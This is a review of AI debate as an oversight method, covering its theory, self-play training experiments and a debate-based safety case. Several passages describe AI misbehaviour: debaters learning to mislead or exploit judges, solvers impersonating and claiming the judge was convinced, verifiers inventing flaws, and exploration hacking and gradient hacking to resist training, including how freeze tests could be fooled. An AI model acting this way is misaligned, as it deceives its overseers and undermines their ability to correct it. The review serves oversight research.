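Standard regret-minimising methods keep track of every available move, which is impossible if a move is a sentence. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, the oracle would be a language model.

Earlier work had shown that an efficient player with only an exact oracle can suffer regret of the order of √N, where N is the number of moves. A player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable, so an opponent can exploit them. Chen and colleagues therefore use a smooth oracle, which adds a random amount to each move's total payoff before choosing the best move. With this oracle, an existing method, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, needs one oracle call per round, and its total regret over T rounds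 is of the order of √(T ln N).

Average regret after T rounds scales as √(ln N / T), so it grows very slowly with the number of possible statements, N. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements, ln N is only 693, and √(ln N / T) falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds. Because debate is zero-sum, low external regret is enough for average play to approach a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also keeps internal regret low, so it reaches correlated equilibria in general-sum games, but at this scale it would need about a million oracle calls in each round.

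The result depends on the oracle finding the best possible statement in a single step. Obfuscated arguments are a problem because no efficient procedure finds the best reply to them, so this assumption excludes the main difficulty that computational limits create for debate. The algorithm also learns only to win, so its average play is honest only if the equilibrium is honest.

In the paper's only experiment, Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to debate 100 reading-comprehension questions but did not train it. The best of three ways of adding randomness improved the judge's answers (one-tailed p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence given the three comparisons.

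*The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) assumes that a small, unknown set of moves is better than all the others. Its algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium in time that doesn't depend on the total number of moves. The assumption is reasonable if most sentences are irrelevant to the debate, but it may fail if the best argument depends on what the opponent has said. When the paper appeared, nobody had adapted the algorithm to large language models.

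### When debaters have to learn the judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify self-play by proving that the side with the correct answer has an efficient strategy that earns more than its opponent's. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that such a strategy can exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule in advance. In each round, debater A proposes an answer, the two debate it, and they see only the verdict, not the true answer.

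One example shows why B has to keep trying. A yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and A has two possible arguments. If A uses the decisive one, the judge answers correctly whatever B replies. If A uses the other, the judge gives whichever answer B's reply supports. A chooses an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and switches to an untried pair when it loses.

If B always attacks, A wins only with the correct answer and the decisive argument, and it finds that pair after 1.5 losses on average. But if B always concedes, A has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. It then wins every debate and gives the wrong answer forever.

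B loses every debate against a perfect A, so by the usual worst-case standard it does no worse by conceding. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure B by its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers A gives is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Trained debaters may well face the same problem with conceding, because B gets little reward for attacking an A that is nearly always right.

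Lechner and colleagues also argue that cooperation can be better than opposition. In another example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret may answer half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This difference seems to come more from the goal of minimising worst-case regret than from the opposition. A is bound to lose about half its debates on one kind of question, even though it knows the answer. It can therefore guess at random on the only question whose answer it doesn't know without making its worst case worse. If A remembered the judge's first verdict on that question, it would also make at most one mistake, even while opposing the other debater.

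Their results on judge errors seem to matter more in practice. Random errors in the verdict leave the equilibrium of a debate unchanged, but they can seriously impair learning. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when the judge is reliable. For every d, there are problems in which k false verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. A learner that sees the true answers would make little more than k mistakes in the long run. So if d is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of rounds, the debaters' error rate can be of the order of 10%. These results concern cooperating debaters and the worst case. A randomised learner can keep its expected mistakes to at most 16dk in any problem with finite d.

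### Training models to win debates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether models that get better at winning also help the judge find the truth. The debaters were versions of Llama3-8B, a fairly small open model, and they debated multiple-choice questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. They could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, and each gave two speeches.

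The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on human verdicts so that it gave reliable probabilities and was less likely to agree with whoever was speaking. They then trained a debater model to imitate debate transcripts by people and GPT-4. Next, the debater debated itself, producing two speeches at each turn, and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. These rewards did not depend on which answer was correct.

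The final model won 67% of its debates against other versions saved during training, up from 31% at the start of self-play. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶).

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Consultants also learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate. The table gives accuracy averaged over all saved versions:

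| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gap between one consultant and a debate comes from hearing both sides. The remaining two points include the effects of both replying to an opponent and training with one. Replies seem to matter little, because verdicts were equally accurate when each debater gave a single speech and could not respond to the other. This fits poorly with the theory, in which an opponent helps mainly by exposing false claims.

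Training against an opponent changed what the models learned. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start of self-play, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. The debaters' skill also carried over to a different judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98. The correlation was 0.51 for the consultants, which seem to have learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

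Arnesen and colleagues found that, over the stretch of training they studied, getting better at the game also made the judge more accurate. They did not measure how close their debaters came to an equilibrium, which would have required freezing the final model and training a new opponent to beat it. They also assigned the answers, so the models never had to decide whether to give a true one.

Their method somewhat resembles averaging. In the second round of self-play, they restarted from the model that had only imitated transcripts and trained it on data from both rounds. The model therefore learned from debates against earlier opponents as well as the latest one, which may have made cycling less likely.

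### Why a prover and an estimator failed to learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which the prover splits a claim into sub-claims and the estimator gives each a probability. They too used QuALITY, but with a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, in both roles. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, rather than a human judge, decided whether the final sub-claims were true.

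The estimator trained in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. The prover trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This schedule follows the theoretical recommendation to train the estimator more often.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's errors fluctuated without a steady trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger versions, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did no better.

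Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed during training, as its distance from the original model stayed almost flat throughout. They remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The measurements therefore suggest that the prover did not converge to anything, although the abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies" or collapse into uninformative equilibria.

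The optimiser is the most obvious cause. Training ran for at most 100 iterations, and the smallest prover had only about 20 updates. In the published debate transcript, the estimator's probabilities stay near 50%, although it had access to the story. A prover could easily beat such an estimator by putting forward an obviously true sub-claim and betting that the estimate was too low, which would gain about 0.5 under the protocol's rules. If training did not find even this strategy, it was far from finding a best response.

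The estimator and the data were also weak. Sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so a correct verdict on one revealed little about the answer. The protocol's theorem assumes stable arguments whose parts the prover can judge, and these models couldn't produce such arguments. Noisy verdicts from the judges weakened the signal for both players.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the protocol itself. Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a result of scale, yet they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The next steps they propose would separate the possible causes by using final claims that a program can check, training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and then freezing it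 while the prover learns. If a capable prover still failed to improve under those conditions, there would be good reason to suspect the protocol's rewards.

### Critics that learn from mathematics

In experiments on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues compared a solver arguing alone, a solver followed by a critic, and a solver who could also answer the critic. They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth during training. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn kept the verdicts more reliable and made the solver more accurate. Adding the solver's rebuttal almost made up for the weaker judge. The solver arguing alone learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced.

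Even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the standard judge did with only a critic. This means the debaters were still finding new ways to mislead the judge, so an early version might be more trustworthy than the final one. In another experiment with trained debaters, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Wells and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

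Shao and colleagues added another layer of checking in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). A verifier model reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. If training rewards only the accuracy of the score, the verifier can score a bad proof correctly but invent the flaws that justify the score. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's critiques, trained a "meta-verifier" to predict these grades, and included the meta-verifier's grade in the verifier's reward. The critiques' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

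The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the rise could come from critiques that it rates highly but that are no better. The payoffs aren't opposed, although Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like". The verifier is rewarded for matching expert grades and for writing critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, and it gains nothing from another model's loss. This probably makes training easier, since the verifier doesn't have to adapt to a changing opponent, but the method requires experts who can grade both proofs and critiques.

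*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) also relies on known answers. A prover solves a problem, then receives a critique from either a helpful or a misleading critic. Training reinforces correct first attempts, replies that resist a misleading critique, and replies that use a helpful one to correct a mistake, so the prover can't succeed by always giving in or never changing its mind. Each round adds new games to the data from all earlier rounds, so here too the model learns from past opponents as well as current ones.

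Many other studies only prompt models to debate, so they can show whether debate helps a judge but not where training would lead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites one such study, which compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in skill, but all four did worse as the supervised model became stronger.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats the game and the training as separate questions. As UK AISI summarises it, a developer has to defend four claims:

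- Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers.
- The model will behave similarly after deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety in the intended use.

The theorems about debate support the sketch's second claim, that the model's error rate is at most ε at an approximate global equilibrium. The first claim, that training reaches such an equilibrium, needs separate evidence because gradient methods may find only a local solution.

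UK AISI makes the same division in its research agenda. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a system will meet its specification if the developer supplies enough good human data, training time and network capacity. It has to come with evidence that training converges. Learning theory can prove convergence to a near-optimal solution for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. UK AISI hopes that theories closer to neural networks, or methods for examining a model's internal workings, could provide the missing evidence.

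Even a model that converges may be wrong on a fraction ε of questions. Standard theory treats these errors as random. If ε is 1% and the model answers a million questions, it can make 10,000 mistakes, and an advanced model might be able to choose which ones. It could be honest on routine questions and save its errors for those where they do the most harm. This is why the sketch needs its fourth claim.

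A model could also prevent training from converging. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately withholds its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour. A debater might be able to find the flaw in an argument but choose not to mention it, so the false argument would win. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a debater raises a certain kind of objection once in a million debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so in 100,000 training debates, however large the reward would have been. Training can therefore fail to reach an equilibrium even when every equilibrium of the game is honest.

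Safety researchers also worry about gradient hacking, in which a model behaves during training in ways that steer the updates to its own weights. The sketch says this could defeat its argument.

Payoffs alone may not show whether training has reached the equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses the prover's average payoff to check whether training has succeeded, but a high payoff could also mean that the estimator has learned badly or is deliberately underperforming.

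One test UK AISI suggests is to freeze one player and keep training the other. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, that is evidence it wasn't holding back. The same test also measures how far the players are from an equilibrium. Suppose that in the running example A always deceives and B never checks, so A wins 90% of the time. If the designer freezes A and B learns to check, A's win rate drops to 30%. At the equilibrium, no B could push A's win rate below 67.5%.

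The test can fail if both players are copies of a model that acts to avoid modification, because the player that is still learning may also deliberately underperform. UK AISI also proposes sampling many answers from a trusted model and taking the best, to estimate how much more reward a debater could get by exploring further. The estimate is only a lower bound, because a trusted model may be too weak to find the best arguments.

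An honest but poorly trained opponent can mislead the designer just as easily. Guan and Hou's prover failed to exploit an estimator whose guesses stayed close to 50%. A designer who froze that estimator and trained the prover against it would have seen no drop in the estimator's reward and wrongly concluded that the estimator was playing well. Before relying on this test, she should plant a weakness in the frozen player and check that the opponent learns to exploit it. UK AISI proposes a version of this check for exploration hacking, in which researchers deliberately train models to hold back and then test which methods detect or prevent it.
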